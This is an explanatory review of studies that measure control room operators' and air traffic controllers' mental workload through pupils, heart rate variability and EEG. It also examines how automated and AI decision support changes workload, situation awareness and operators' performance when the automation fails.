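Studies disagree about whether wide pupils go with better or worse performance. In studies of mental fatigue, people's pupils shrink and their performance gets worse as the hours pass, whereas in studies of workload, pupils widen and performance gets worse as the task gets harder. Pütz, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, argue that mental effort explains both findings, because pupil size reflects the effort people invest, while their performance also depends on how much effort the task requires.

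Suppose an upset requires 5 units of effort and the operator invests 4. If the operator tries harder and invests 5, the pupils widen and performance improves. If instead the upset gets worse and requires 9 units, and the operator responds by investing 6, the pupils widen but the shortfall grows from 1 unit to 3, so performance gets worse. The possibilities look like this:

| What changes | Pupils | Performance |
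|---|---|---|
| The operator tries harder at the same task | Wider | Better |
| The task gets harder and extra effort only partly makes up for it | Wider | Worse |
| The operator tires or loses interest | Narrower | Worse |
| The operator learns the task, or the task gets easier | Narrower | The same or better |

A decision support tool that works should produce the pattern in the last row, while one that makes operators passive could produce the pattern in the row above.

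To test the argument, Pütz and colleagues had 50 people, with an average age of 24, watch fifteen gauges on a screen. Whenever a gauge reached the end of its scale, they had to click a button below it as fast as possible. The task ran for ten blocks of nine minutes, with 27 of these events in each. Easy and hard blocks alternated, and in the hard ones the gauges moved faster and less predictably. In the last two blocks, participants earned points for fast responses and could win a €5 bonus. The lighting stayed constant. After every block, participants rated their fatigue, their engagement and how effortful the task had felt.

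The table below converts the estimates from their statistical models into plain changes. RMSSD is the index of heart rate variability.

| Measure | Hard block compared with easy | Each additional block | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median response time | About doubled | No significant change | Fell by 39% in hard blocks and 56% in easy ones |
| Pupil diameter | No significant change | Fell by about 0.01 mm | Rose by 0.12 mm |
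| RMSSD | No significant change | Rose by about 2% | Rose by about 12% |
| Rated engagement (0–100) | No significant change | Fell by about 3 points | Rose by 26 points |
| Perceived effort (0–220) | No significant change | Rose by 4 points | Fell by 24 points |

The most important result for comparing control room interfaces is in the first column, where response times doubled in the hard blocks but neither pupil diameter nor ratings differed. Participants apparently responded later when the gauges sped up instead of trying harder. A researcher who measured only their pupils would have concluded that the two versions of the task were equally demanding.

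Pupil size slightly improved the prediction of response times over the whole experiment. After allowing for whether a block was easy or hard, a pupil 0.1 mm wider than that person's average went with responses about 12% faster. Block difficulty alone explained 37% of the variation in response times, on a logarithmic scale, and adding pupil size raised this to 39%.

Almost all of the relationship between pupil size and response time came from the reward. In the first eight blocks, which had no reward, pupil size did not significantly predict response times, and the estimate had the opposite sign. In the hard blocks among those eight, people responded more slowly when their pupils were wider, with a correlation of 0.20. In the hard blocks among the last four, which included the reward, the same people doing the same task with the same eye tracker responded faster when their pupils were wider,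 with a correlation of −0.44.

To explain the first eight blocks, Pütz and colleagues suggest that the task was easy enough for people to keep up their performance with less effort, or that they were still learning it. They acknowledge that they came up with these explanations after seeing the data. They also cannot rule out that the reward raised people's general arousal, which could widen the pupils and speed up responses without any change in mental effort.

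Heart rate variability, measured as RMSSD, should fall when people are more motivated, but it rose. The reward always came at the end, so its effect is confounded with the gradual rise in RMSSD over the session. Pütz and colleagues therefore consider the heart result less reliable than the pupil result.

Clicking on a gauge is also very different from diagnosing a failing reactor. Operators may well try harder when a plant drifts towards a trip, so pupil size could follow difficulty better then than it did in this experiment. The nine-minute averages may also have hidden brief pupil responses in the hard blocks.

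### Detecting overload live

The engineers' long-term aim is a system that detects overload as it happens and alerts a supervisor or changes the display. The Srinivasan group has since trained models for this. *Fusion of EEG and Eye-Tracking Based Metrics for Characterizing the Cognitive State* (Iqbal, Srinivasan and Srinivasan, 2022) describes an experiment in which ten participants repeatedly ran the ethanol plant while a Tobii eye tracker recorded their eyes and a single electrode recorded their EEG, the electrical activity of the brain. The 81 trials, each with six disturbances, gave 438 recordings after some losses.

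Srinivasan, Iqbal and Srinivasan (2023), in *Fusion of Eye-Tracking and Electroencephalography (EEG) Based Metrics*, then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to estimate workload from these recordings. It was right 45% of the time with EEG alone and about 69% of the time with EEG, pupil size, pupil fluctuations and gaze together. In the journal version, *Multi-class classification of control room operators' cognitive workload* (Iqbal, Srinivasan and Srinivasan, 2024), the model classified workload as low, medium or high, so guessing would be right a third of the time if the three levels were equally common. Combining the signals raised accuracy by up to 22%.

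These figures matter for a control room only if the model works on operators who were not in the training data. The 2023 summary includes an "operator independent" model with an accuracy of about 67%, but the researchers may still have trained and tested this single model for all operators on the same ten people.

The difference can be large. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers shuffle all the recordings, train on most of them and test on the rest, so every participant usually appears in both parts. A model can then score well by recognising people, without having learned anything about workload. For example, if one participant has naturally wide pupils and mostly high-workload recordings, the model can learn to label that person's remaining recordings "high". This can easily happen with pupil size. In the gauge experiment, stable differences between people accounted for about 90% of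 the variation in average pupil diameter, and the experimental conditions for about 3%.

The stricter test is to train a model on all participants but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each participant. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025), on a virtual-reality game that adapts to the player's mental load, reviews earlier models and notes that accuracy falls sharply under this test. In one study that used the test, the best model combined gaze with skin conductance and distinguished two levels of load correctly 69.59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Another study claimed to estimate load in real time but had only simulated this afterwards using recordings.

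Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms, because operators usually succeed. At the 91% success rate of the students at the ethanol plant, a detector that caught 80% of failures and wrongly flagged 20% of successes would flag about 7 failures and 18 successes in every 100 tasks, so roughly seven in ten warnings would be false. The proportion would be higher in a real plant, where operators fail less often, and the operators receiving the warnings might already be dealing with an alarm flood.

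Researchers are closer to using eye tracking live outside process plants than in them. *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates* estimates workload from the pupils alone so that a robot can adapt to its human partner. For process plants, *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review of simulation models that run alongside a real process, still describes turning gaze or EEG signals into operator alerts as challenging, partly because it requires specialised algorithms and robust computing infrastructure.

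Amazu and colleagues (2025) avoid eye trackers and EEG caps because operators may find them intrusive in daily work. They use data the control system already records, such as process values and the operator's inputs, to predict whether the operator will respond correctly to an alarm. These logs are a weak guide to workload, but a supervisor may care more about the predicted response.

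## Measurements on working operators in energy, cement and traffic control rooms

Researchers cannot schedule the alarms or keep the light steady in a working control room, but two teams have taken bodily measurements from operators on the job. One team worked in an Australian electricity control room and the other in cement, city traffic and power plant control centres. Neither tested AI support, so their results show only how well the measures follow demand in real work.

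### An electricity control room in Brisbane

For *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (2022), Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues studied a control room of the Australian Energy Market Operator that covers Queensland, Victoria and Tasmania. Each operator works at seven screens on a desk about three metres long. The three operators who took part had less than one year, 15 years and nearly 30 years of experience.

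Serious disturbances are rare, so for two days the researchers recorded the newcomer and the 15-year operator during their yearly training in a replica of the control room. The exercises simulated a bushfire that cut the link between two states' networks, a cyber attack that fed in false data, and a bushfire in Tasmania. On the next two days the researchers recorded the newcomer and the 30-year operator on live shifts, at the morning handover and on a routine afternoon.

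Electrodes on both wrists picked up the heartbeat, from which the researchers calculated RMSSD, the index of heart rate variability. After each session, operators filled in the Workload Profile, a questionnaire that asks them to rate from 0 to 100 how much attention each of eight kinds of activity took, such as perceiving, choosing a response, listening and speaking. The score is the average of the eight ratings. One operator at a time wore eye-tracking glasses, which the researchers used to follow gaze but not to measure pupil size.

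The table shows both measures at the start and end of each training session. A lower heart value should mean more strain.

| Training session | Newcomer: rated workload | Newcomer: heart value | 15-year operator: rated workload | 15-year operator: heart value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network separation, part 1 | 7 → 50 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 28 → 55 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Network separation, part 2 | 56 → 39 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 69, steady | 0.81, steady |
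| Cyber attack | 71 → 15 | Lost to noise | 59 → 81 | 0.79 → 0.815 |
| Tasmanian bushfire, part 1 | 10 → 90 | 0.69 → 0.65 | 31 → 100 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| Tasmanian bushfire, part 2 | 90 → 50 | 0.63 → 0.59 | 100, steady | 0.76 → 0.73 |

If both measures followed workload, the heart value would fall whenever the rating rose. They moved as expected in only two of the seven cases where both changed. Some of the heart changes are tiny and may be noise, but the newcomer's are larger and also disagree with the ratings.

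The reported RMSSD values lie between 0.59 and 0.89 and have no unit, whereas RMSSD is usually a few tens of milliseconds. They would fit the average time between heartbeats in seconds (0.69 seconds is 87 beats a minute), so the columns may show that instead. A lower value would still mean more strain, but the study would then have no data on heart rate variability.

At one point in the first bushfire session, the newcomer's workload rating and heart signal did not match. While the others checked whether the reconfigured network was secure, the newcomer mostly watched and later rated that phase at only 10. But the newcomer's heart value fell from about 0.69 to 0.65, and a supervisor who saw only that signal would have thought the newcomer was one of the busiest people in the room. Afzal and colleagues attributed the fall to stress as the situation grew more complicated.

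The same event can also raise one operator's workload and lower another's. After the team discovered the cyber attack, the newcomer's workload rating fell sharply and the rating of the operator with 15 years' experience rose, because the experienced operator was dealing with the attack. When a support tool is tested, it might therefore seem to lower one operator's workload when a colleague has taken over the job.

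The measures did agree on the hardest session, the second part of the Tasmanian exercise. The operator with 15 years' experience rated every phase at 100 and commented that there was too much to do, and both operators' heart values reached their lowest point of the training days. Bodily measures may be better for identifying an extreme hour than for ranking ordinary ones.

Afzal and colleagues conclude that unexpected events raise cognitive load above its normal level. Only the newcomer worked in both training and routine operation, and that operator's results conflict. The heart values on the two routine afternoons, 0.89 and 0.81, indicated a much calmer state than in training. But the newcomer rated those afternoons at 80, almost as high as the 84 given to a short-notice outage in training. Afzal and colleagues advise caution in comparing heart values from different days.

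Load also depended on the point in the working cycle. The first handover came after five days off, and the newcomer rated its load at 90. The next morning, with only one night to catch up on, the newcomer's rating was 50. The operator with 30 years' experience rated the two handovers at 83 and 84, but that operator's gaze shifted from the alarm summary on the first morning to a pattern much like that of a routine afternoon on the second.

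The gaze recordings are the measurements most relevant to decision support. On routine afternoons, the 30-year operator spent about half the time looking at one screen. During the Tasmanian exercise, the 15-year operator spent around 40% of some phases looking at the screen with the written procedure and kept switching to other screens to carry it out. The procedures are Word documents that operators have to find by hand among hundreds. Software that brought up the right one would remove this search, though the study does not show how much this would reduce workload.

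### Forty operators in three kinds of control centre

Fallahi, Motamedzade and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of operators’ mental workload using physiological and subjective measures*, recorded more people for much less time. All 40 volunteers were men, of whom 16 worked in power plant control, 16 in city traffic control and 8 in cement plant control. The researchers interviewed operators and supervisors to find out when the load was usually low and when it was high.

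Over two days, the researchers made four five-minute recordings of each man: at rest in a quiet room, during a low-load period, during a high-load period, and in a quiet room at the end of the shift, which they called recovery. They recorded the heart's electrical activity (ECG) and took an EEG from a single electrode on top of the head. In the EEG they looked at theta waves, which tend to strengthen with mental effort, and the faster alpha waves, which tend to weaken. The men also filled in a weighted NASA-TLX, which counts each of the six aspects according to how important the person considers it.

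| Measure | Rest | Low load | High load | Recovery | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | – | 52.1 | 63.4 | – | Yes |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 75.9 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 80.0 | Yes |
| RMSSD (ms) | 77.5 | 83.2 | 76.8 | 108.7 | No |
| LF/HF | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Theta (µV) | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 10.4 | Yes |
| Alpha (µV) | 10.8 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 10.3 | Yes |

Heart rate was highest during recovery, when the men were sitting in a quiet room, and LF/HF stayed at its high-load value. Heart rate alone therefore could not distinguish a man at the end of his shift from one in the middle of a busy period. The strain of the shift may have lingered, or the time of day may have mattered. Theta and alpha did reverse direction once the work stopped.

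The rise in NASA-TLX scores is less convincing than it looks, because operators had helped define which periods were busy. A count of alarms or cars would have given the researchers an independent measure of how busy each period was.

NASA-TLX scores differed between all three sites and were highest in traffic control. Heart rate and theta differed between traffic control and the other two sites, but not between the cement plant and the power plant. For RMSSD, LF/HF, alpha and SDNN (another index of heart rate variability), the change across the four recordings did not differ significantly between sites. The traffic operators were also about five years younger than the power plant operators and had half their experience, so the heart rate difference may reflect age and experience as well as workload.

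The statistics contain errors that a reader should know about. The degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people and groups, fit 57 people in four groups, not 40 in three. Fallahi and colleagues also give the effect on heart rate a size of 0.608, which would mean that the differences between the four recordings account for 61% of the relevant variation. The standard formula for this effect size is

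η² = F × df₁ / (F × df₁ + df₂)

where df₁ and df₂ are the two degrees of freedom. With their own figures (F = 4.643, df₁ = 1.864 and df₂ = 98.812) it gives 0.08. For theta and alpha, the formula reproduces the printed sizes of 0.195 and 0.484. Of the bodily signals, alpha therefore responded most clearly, and the heart rate effect was small.

### Which measures respond consistently

The 2025 review by Diarra and colleagues covers 35 studies of workers, or similar groups such as cadets, in real or near-real conditions, including simulators. Among the heart measures, the heart rate variability ratio LF/HF gave the most consistent result, rising with workload in traffic control, office work, shipping and assembly work. Heart rate rose in most of the studies that reported it, but not significantly in the office study or in one on ships. Pupils widened with workload in factories, a chemical plant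 simulation and surgery, though another surgical study found no significant effect.

Skin conductance rose with workload in a flight simulator and in assembly work. Among air traffic controllers in a realistic simulation, an index built from theta and alpha brain waves closely followed the controllers' own ratings of workload, but such indices may need frequent recalibration. Salivary cortisol, a stress hormone, showed no relation to workload in office workers or power plant technicians. In one air traffic control study, oxygen levels in the front of the brain stopped rising while the controllers' ratings kept climbing, much as pupils stopped widening when strings of digits grew too long.

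Diarra and colleagues also recommend RMSSD, but the evidence for it is weaker. The clearest support comes from the office study and from an earlier study of 16 traffic operators by Fallahi's team, in which RMSSD fell as traffic grew denser. The review's summary table leaves out the 40-man study, where RMSSD did not change significantly. In the gauge-watching experiment by Pütz and colleagues, RMSSD rose when rewards made people try harder. The review lists results without pooling them, and its standard for calling a measure effective is low. For example, it counts speech features as effective based on a single field study.

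Fixed heart-rate thresholds don't help either. The review cites a study of 28 workers in machine processing that classed 70 to 100 beats a minute as low workload and 100 to 125 as moderate. By that scale, Fallahi's operators had a low workload even in their busiest periods. The scale covers physical and mental work together, and sitting at a screen barely raises heart rate.

Bodily measures can also vary with skill. In *Control Room Operators’ Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019) recorded 38 controllers of Australian power distribution networks for two 20-minute periods of a normal workday. Brain oxygenation rose less in controllers who had done better on a test of recognising telltale patterns in network faults. The researchers adjusted for how busy each controller felt, since they could not control the work itself. Eye movements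 did not differ significantly between the more and less skilled groups. A support tool may therefore do little to reduce brain activity in a skilled crew.

Simulator results can overstate how well these measures work on shift. *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* found that heart rate and its variability changed with the workload of 22 nuclear operators during a simulated accident. But in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) combined wristband signals into an index of vigilance and strain. The index changed significantly over simulator sessions in 13 trainees (p = 0.004) but not over live shifts in 38 controllers (p = 0.084).

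Measures may also disagree because they operate over different timescales, as Radüntz, Mühlhausen and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Cardiovascular Biomarkers’ Inherent Timescales in Mental Workload Assessment*. A Workload Profile rating covers a whole phase, during which heart rate may rise and fall many times.

### Recording people who are on duty

When equipment fails, researchers cannot stop the work to fix it. In Brisbane, the glasses lost their connection during the first training session, so Afzal and colleagues have no gaze data for the phase in which two lines failed. They had placed electrodes on the wrist, which is less intrusive than the chest but gives a noisier signal. The electrodes rubbed on the desk and made the newcomer's whole recording of the cyber attack useless. Sturman and colleagues lost the eye data of two people in one session and three in the other because of calibration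 problems.

Such losses are probably not random, because an operator reaching for a phone and turning between screens disturbs the sensors more than one quietly watching. The gaps may therefore cluster in the busiest minutes, in which case an average of the remaining data will understate the load.

Fallahi and colleagues asked operators to move as little as possible and not to talk to colleagues during the recordings. This kept movement and speech from disturbing the signal, but it also changed the work. In the Brisbane exercises, operators talked far more once something had gone wrong, to agree on decisions and to tell the other control room what they were doing. Recordings that require silence cannot capture this part of an emergency.

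Eye trackers are especially sensitive to light and eyewear. In *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*, Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues (2021) list sunlight, spectacles, contact lenses, dry air and a poor fit on the face among the things that spoil the data. Researchers control the conditions, recalibrate often and exclude people whose eyes do not track well, but none of this is practical in everyday work. A desk with seven screens also exposes the eyes to changing brightness, which is a problem for measuring pupil size.

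The operators also have to agree to be measured. In Brisbane they signed a new consent form before every session, which gave them regular chances to withdraw. But their employer paid for the study, and it is harder to refuse an employer than a university. Fallahi and colleagues wanted to record every operator in the control centres they studied, but some refused, for reasons the researchers don't give.

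One possibility is that operators fear being monitored, and researchers' own proposals make that fear reasonable. Fallahi and colleagues suggest that managers could use workload measurements to organise staff. Sturman and colleagues write that their skills test could identify operators who are better able to sustain attention. A study in the 2025 review proposes that people whose voices grow less loud under load may be better suited to flying or air traffic control. Operators who are told that a sensor will help to evaluate new software therefore have good reason to ask who else will see the recordings.

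Anonymity is also hard to promise in a small control room. Afzal and colleagues give no names, but they identify the workplace and each operator's years of experience, and they report that the newcomer felt jittery and nervous. Coworkers could easily work out who that was. If operators who worry about their performance tend to refuse to take part because they could be identified, the volunteers will be calmer than the crew as a whole, and a study will miss some of the people a support tool might help most.

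## Air traffic control: workload with automated advice, and what happens when the advice fails

Researchers have been testing automated advice on air traffic controllers since at least the early 2000s, in simulators where they can make the software fail on purpose. A controller watches a sector of airspace on a radar display and keeps the aircraft apart, typically by five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come closer than this unless somebody acts.

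Controllers find conflicts by comparing the routes, heights and speeds of pairs of aircraft. The number of pairs grows much faster than the traffic, from 45 pairs with 10 aircraft to 190 with 20. Software can compare them all instantly, so conflict detection is an obvious job to automate. But the controller then has to read and judge the alerts, and notice any conflict the software has missed.

### The work that automation leaves to people

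The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work more difficult. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. They also expect the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Experienced process operators change a setting with few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while beginners overshoot and the process swings around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored for years may control the plant like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

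The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer does not have time to do this.

Vigilance studies found that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check each of the computer's decisions as it happens, because the computer is usually installed to decide faster than they can and take more into account. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

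The evidence she cited on workload was mixed. In one study, a system performed worse with a computer aid because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulator. She inferred that aids are most useful when workload is high. Yet an earlier researcher observed that people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. People may therefore refuse help when it would be most useful.

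Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wrote, the computer should reach those decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also expected the most reliable systems to need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

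She based this argument on scattered studies of process control and flying, and did not test it in an experiment of her own. Experimenters have since tested one part of it in simulated air traffic control. Participants first judged whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict themselves, then supervised automation that did some or all of this work. When the automation failed, those with better manual skill stepped in faster and more accurately, although skill did not explain a substantial part of the differences between people. The result supports the claim that manual skill matters when people take over from automation, but it does not show that relying on automation erodes that skill. Showing that would take a comparison over months or years.

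### Certified controllers with automated aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The simulation followed a proposal called Free Flight, under which pilots would choose their own heading, height and speed and keep clear of one another. Controllers would manage the overall flow and intervene only if two aircraft came too close. This would make a controller's job much more like that of a plant operator watching an automated process.

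In the first experiment, the automated aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

Controllers with the aid probably spent less effort comparing pairs of aircraft themselves, which would explain both the lower workload and the missed conflict. The experiments do not prove this, because a controller could search just as much and still miss a conflict by giving more weight to the absence of an alert than to a doubtful pair on the radar.

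Results about failures are also less certain than results about routine work. Realistic failures are rare, so each controller can face only one or a few before starting to expect them. If 20 controllers each face one conflict that the automation misses, one controller noticing it by chance raises the detection rate by five percentage points.

An earlier simulation for the US Federal Aviation Administration found instead that more automation increased controllers' workload and lowered their situation awareness. In *Decision support automation research in the en route air traffic control environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002), sixteen certified controllers handled two levels of traffic with different amounts of automated support, starting from paper flight strips. US controllers of cruising traffic often work in pairs, in which the radar controller talks to the pilots and the data controller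 plans ahead and coordinates with other sectors. With more automation, the data controllers looked less at the radar display and more at the decision support tool, but they looked at the radar more when traffic was heavier. Where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated the controllers higher with more automation.

This is the clearest case of support shifting work from one task to another. The data controllers had an additional display to read, which left them less attention for the aircraft. The aid that Metzger and Parasuraman tested did one job that controllers otherwise do by laborious comparison, which may be why it reduced workload. Familiarity may also have mattered in the FAA simulation, because controllers who have used paper strips for years need extra effort at first to use any replacement.

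### Eighteen experiments combined

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided automation into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as higher in degree if it covered a later stage or more stages, or did more within a stage.

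The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. In each experiment they ranked the versions by degree of automation and by result, and treated two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of versions. When there are no ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in which the version with more automation has the higher result and D the number in which it has the lower one. Suppose an experiment compares manual work, alerts and full advice. If workload falls at each step, τ is −1. If workload falls with alerts but rises above its starting level with full advice, τ is +0.33. The table gives the average over the experiments that measured each outcome.

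| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ as automation increases | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Routine performance on a second task done alongside | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

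Onnasch and colleagues concluded that more automation helps while it works but hurts when it fails, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall further.

The evidence is weakest on workload. Six of the twelve experiments found that workload fell with more automation, four found no change and two a strong increase. The p-values are also one-sided, so the researchers tested only for changes in the direction they expected. An ordinary two-sided test would double them, to about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown, 0.10 for awareness and 0.11 for workload. Only the gain in routine performance would remain clearly significant.

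The method also ignores the size of effects. A drop of 3 points on a workload questionnaire counts as much as a drop of 30 if both are significant, and a real effect in a small experiment counts as no change if it misses significance. Metzger and Parasuraman reported better performance and lower workload with a reliable aid, but their controller study entered the analysis with a τ of 0 on every outcome.

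The most influential finding comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The second kind tended to go with better routine performance (average τ = +0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (average τ = −0.90). The researchers suggest that people remember and understand a situation better when they choose the action themselves, so those who leave the choice to software are less prepared when it fails.

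If the meta-analysis is right, decision support systems in control rooms are the riskier kind of automation, since they recommend an action as well as diagnosing the problem. But only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group that led the meta-analysis. The finding is a hypothesis worth attention, but two experiments cannot establish a threshold.

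Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work at all. In a published reply to the human factors researcher David Kaber, who had himself noted the inconsistent trends of individual experiments, they argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They prefer to study complex settings directly and draw design principles from them. Their objection means that a designer can't use the table to predict what an additional piece of automation would do in a particular control room, but it doesn't refute the lumberjack effect.

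In one experiment in the meta-analysis, Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation (General Aviation News, 2009). After the automation failed, those who had used more of it were less able to detect collisions. She thought that people with a lot of automation rely on it too much and then find it hard to take back control. The effect on awareness was among the strongest in the meta-analysis (τ = −0.91), but her participants were trained for the experiment and did not have years of radar experience.

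### Imperfect advice that still helped

Advice does not always make people worse at handling its errors. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment in which 24 participants used software that suggested how to resolve conflicts. Half had medium traffic and half had heavy. Each participant worked manually, with reliable advice, and with two forms of unreliable advice, one that left a short time before a secondary conflict and one that left a long time.

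The advice improved performance and reduced workload without lowering situation awareness, and it helped even when it was unreliable. The researchers concluded that such an aid is useful as long as its reliability stays above a threshold.

This conflicts with the idea that danger begins when software starts choosing actions. One possible reason is that people notice some errors more easily than others. If the software misses a conflict, only a controller who is still searching will find it. A poor suggested resolution at least directs the controller to the two aircraft involved, and the controller can check and reject it. Repetition may also have helped, because people who have worked through a whole block of unreliable advice know that it can be wrong, whereas in a real control room the first error may come after months of good advice.

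Another experiment tested whether simple automation can protect people from the failures of more advanced automation. Its 192 participants had software that highlighted conflicts and near misses, software that resolved the conflicts, or both. The automation failed once. When only the resolving software failed, participants who also had the highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds faster than those who had the resolving software alone, and they missed it less often. A control room could apply this idea by using an independent alarm system to check the software that gives advice. The protection depends on the two systems not failing together, as they would if both used the same faulty sensor.

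### Why people stop checking

Researchers distinguish two errors that come from relying too much on automation. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the software gave no warning. In an error of commission, the person follows the software's advice without noticing that it is wrong.

Relying on good software can be reasonable, as some invented figures show. Suppose a sector has five conflicts per shift, the software detects 99% of them, and a controller working alone detects 90%. Over 200 shifts there are 1,000 conflicts, and the software misses 10, or one every 20 shifts. A controller who kept searching as thoroughly as before would catch about nine of those ten, while one who relied on the software would catch none.

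The thorough controller makes those nine catches by searching fully on all 200 shifts, and on 19 shifts out of 20 the search finds nothing the software has missed. Most people would gradually search less, and their workload would fall. For an airline passenger, however, nine missed conflicts matter more than the controllers' workload. Better software does not remove the problem, because a controller who sees a failure every 200 shifts has even less reason to search than one who sees a failure every 20.

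Losing trust in the aid does not necessarily make people resume their own search either. In the experiment with imperfect resolution advice, participants trusted the aid less when it was unreliable but depended on it just as much. A trust questionnaire may therefore not show how people use the advice.

### Newer studies of AI advice

Most of these experiments used conventional software or simulated automation. Newer systems that use machine learning raise the same questions, and their operators may also be unable to see why a model recommends something. Bainbridge advised that a computer should make decisions by methods its operators can follow, which is hard to achieve with a large neural network.

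Researchers have rarely tested AI decision support with air traffic controllers. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, reviewed 81 studies of AI-based support in control rooms and examined 25 recent ones closely. Only one of the 25 concerned air traffic control, and it was about predicting when flights would need a new route. Eleven of the 25 involved users in the evaluation.

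In the review, 20 studies addressed situation awareness, 12 addressed trust, and 7 addressed explainability, but only 3 addressed all three. These themes interact in ways that affect workload. For example, an explanation may help an operator spot bad advice, but reading it takes time in an emergency. Mancuso and colleagues found that researchers often cite trust but seldom measure it rigorously, and they recommend following operators over longer periods. A study that lasts one afternoon can't show whether operators check advice less after using it for a year.

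Three of the 25 studies either used eye tracking or other measures from the formaldehyde plant simulator or dealt with closely related AI support. One of the three was the experiment in which operators with AI support had lower awareness scores.

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (2026) reports the same trade-off among production line operators who worked through scenarios with different levels of AI support. The study used questionnaires, objective indicators of workload and measures of time. Workload fell as automation increased, but operators became slower and less accurate in unusual situations. Poorly designed output led some operators to trust the system too much and others to be too cautious.

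Thoroughly checking the software's advice takes about as much effort as diagnosing a problem alone, so the same software can raise one operator's workload and lower another's, and a group average may hide both changes. The researchers recommend AI support that adapts to the operator and gives clear explanations, which they say supports trust and keeps workload balanced. The study supports the direction of the trade-off, but production-line workers have different tasks and time limits from controllers managing a radar sector.

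### Estimating a controller's workload from the eyes

If advice can leave controllers with too little to do as well as too much, a supervisor would benefit from a running estimate of their workload. In *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) draw on experience in the tower of Poland's busiest airport to describe the job as orderly periods interrupted by quickly developing peaks. They note that projects to monitor controllers are still being tested. They propose developing the sensors in stages, from volunteers playing simple air traffic games to controllers at work, so that researchers drop useless measurements before taking up controllers' time.

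Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues, in *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, used conditions much closer to the real job. Eighteen licensed Swedish controllers, with an average of almost 20 years' experience, each handled light, moderate and heavy traffic in a radar simulator, in runs of 35 to 45 minutes. Two infrared cameras below the main screen recorded pupils, blinks, fixations, saccades and head movements.

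Every three minutes a sound prompted the controllers to rate their workload aloud from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 to 3 means they can handle the situation without major disturbance, and 4 to 6 means they have to limit the traffic they accept. Few ratings were above 4, so the researchers called 1 low, 2 or 3 medium, and 4 or more high. Their "high" workload therefore includes situations that are still well under control. The researchers think the controllers gave few higher ratings because experienced controllers are used to demanding conditions and may also prefer not to admit to strain.

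The recordings gave 667 three-minute slots, each summarised by 42 features such as the average blink duration and the median pupil diameter. The researchers then trained eight kinds of model to predict the ratings. They scored them with F1, which combines precision P (the share of slots labelled high that really were high) and recall R (the share of high slots that the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

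They calculated F1 for each level of workload and averaged the results, so that the rare high-workload slots counted as much as the common ones. This is sensible because workload was high in only about 20% of the slots in the heavy scenario and almost none in the other two. A model that always predicted "not high" would be right about 93% of the time, but its average F1 would be only about 0.48.

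The best model scored 0.870 at separating high workload from the rest and 0.788 at distinguishing all three levels. With only seven features, it reached 0.864 on the simpler task. Pupil size was among the most useful features throughout, especially how much the right pupil varied within a slot. Head movements helped a little, as the best score on the simpler task without them was 0.832.

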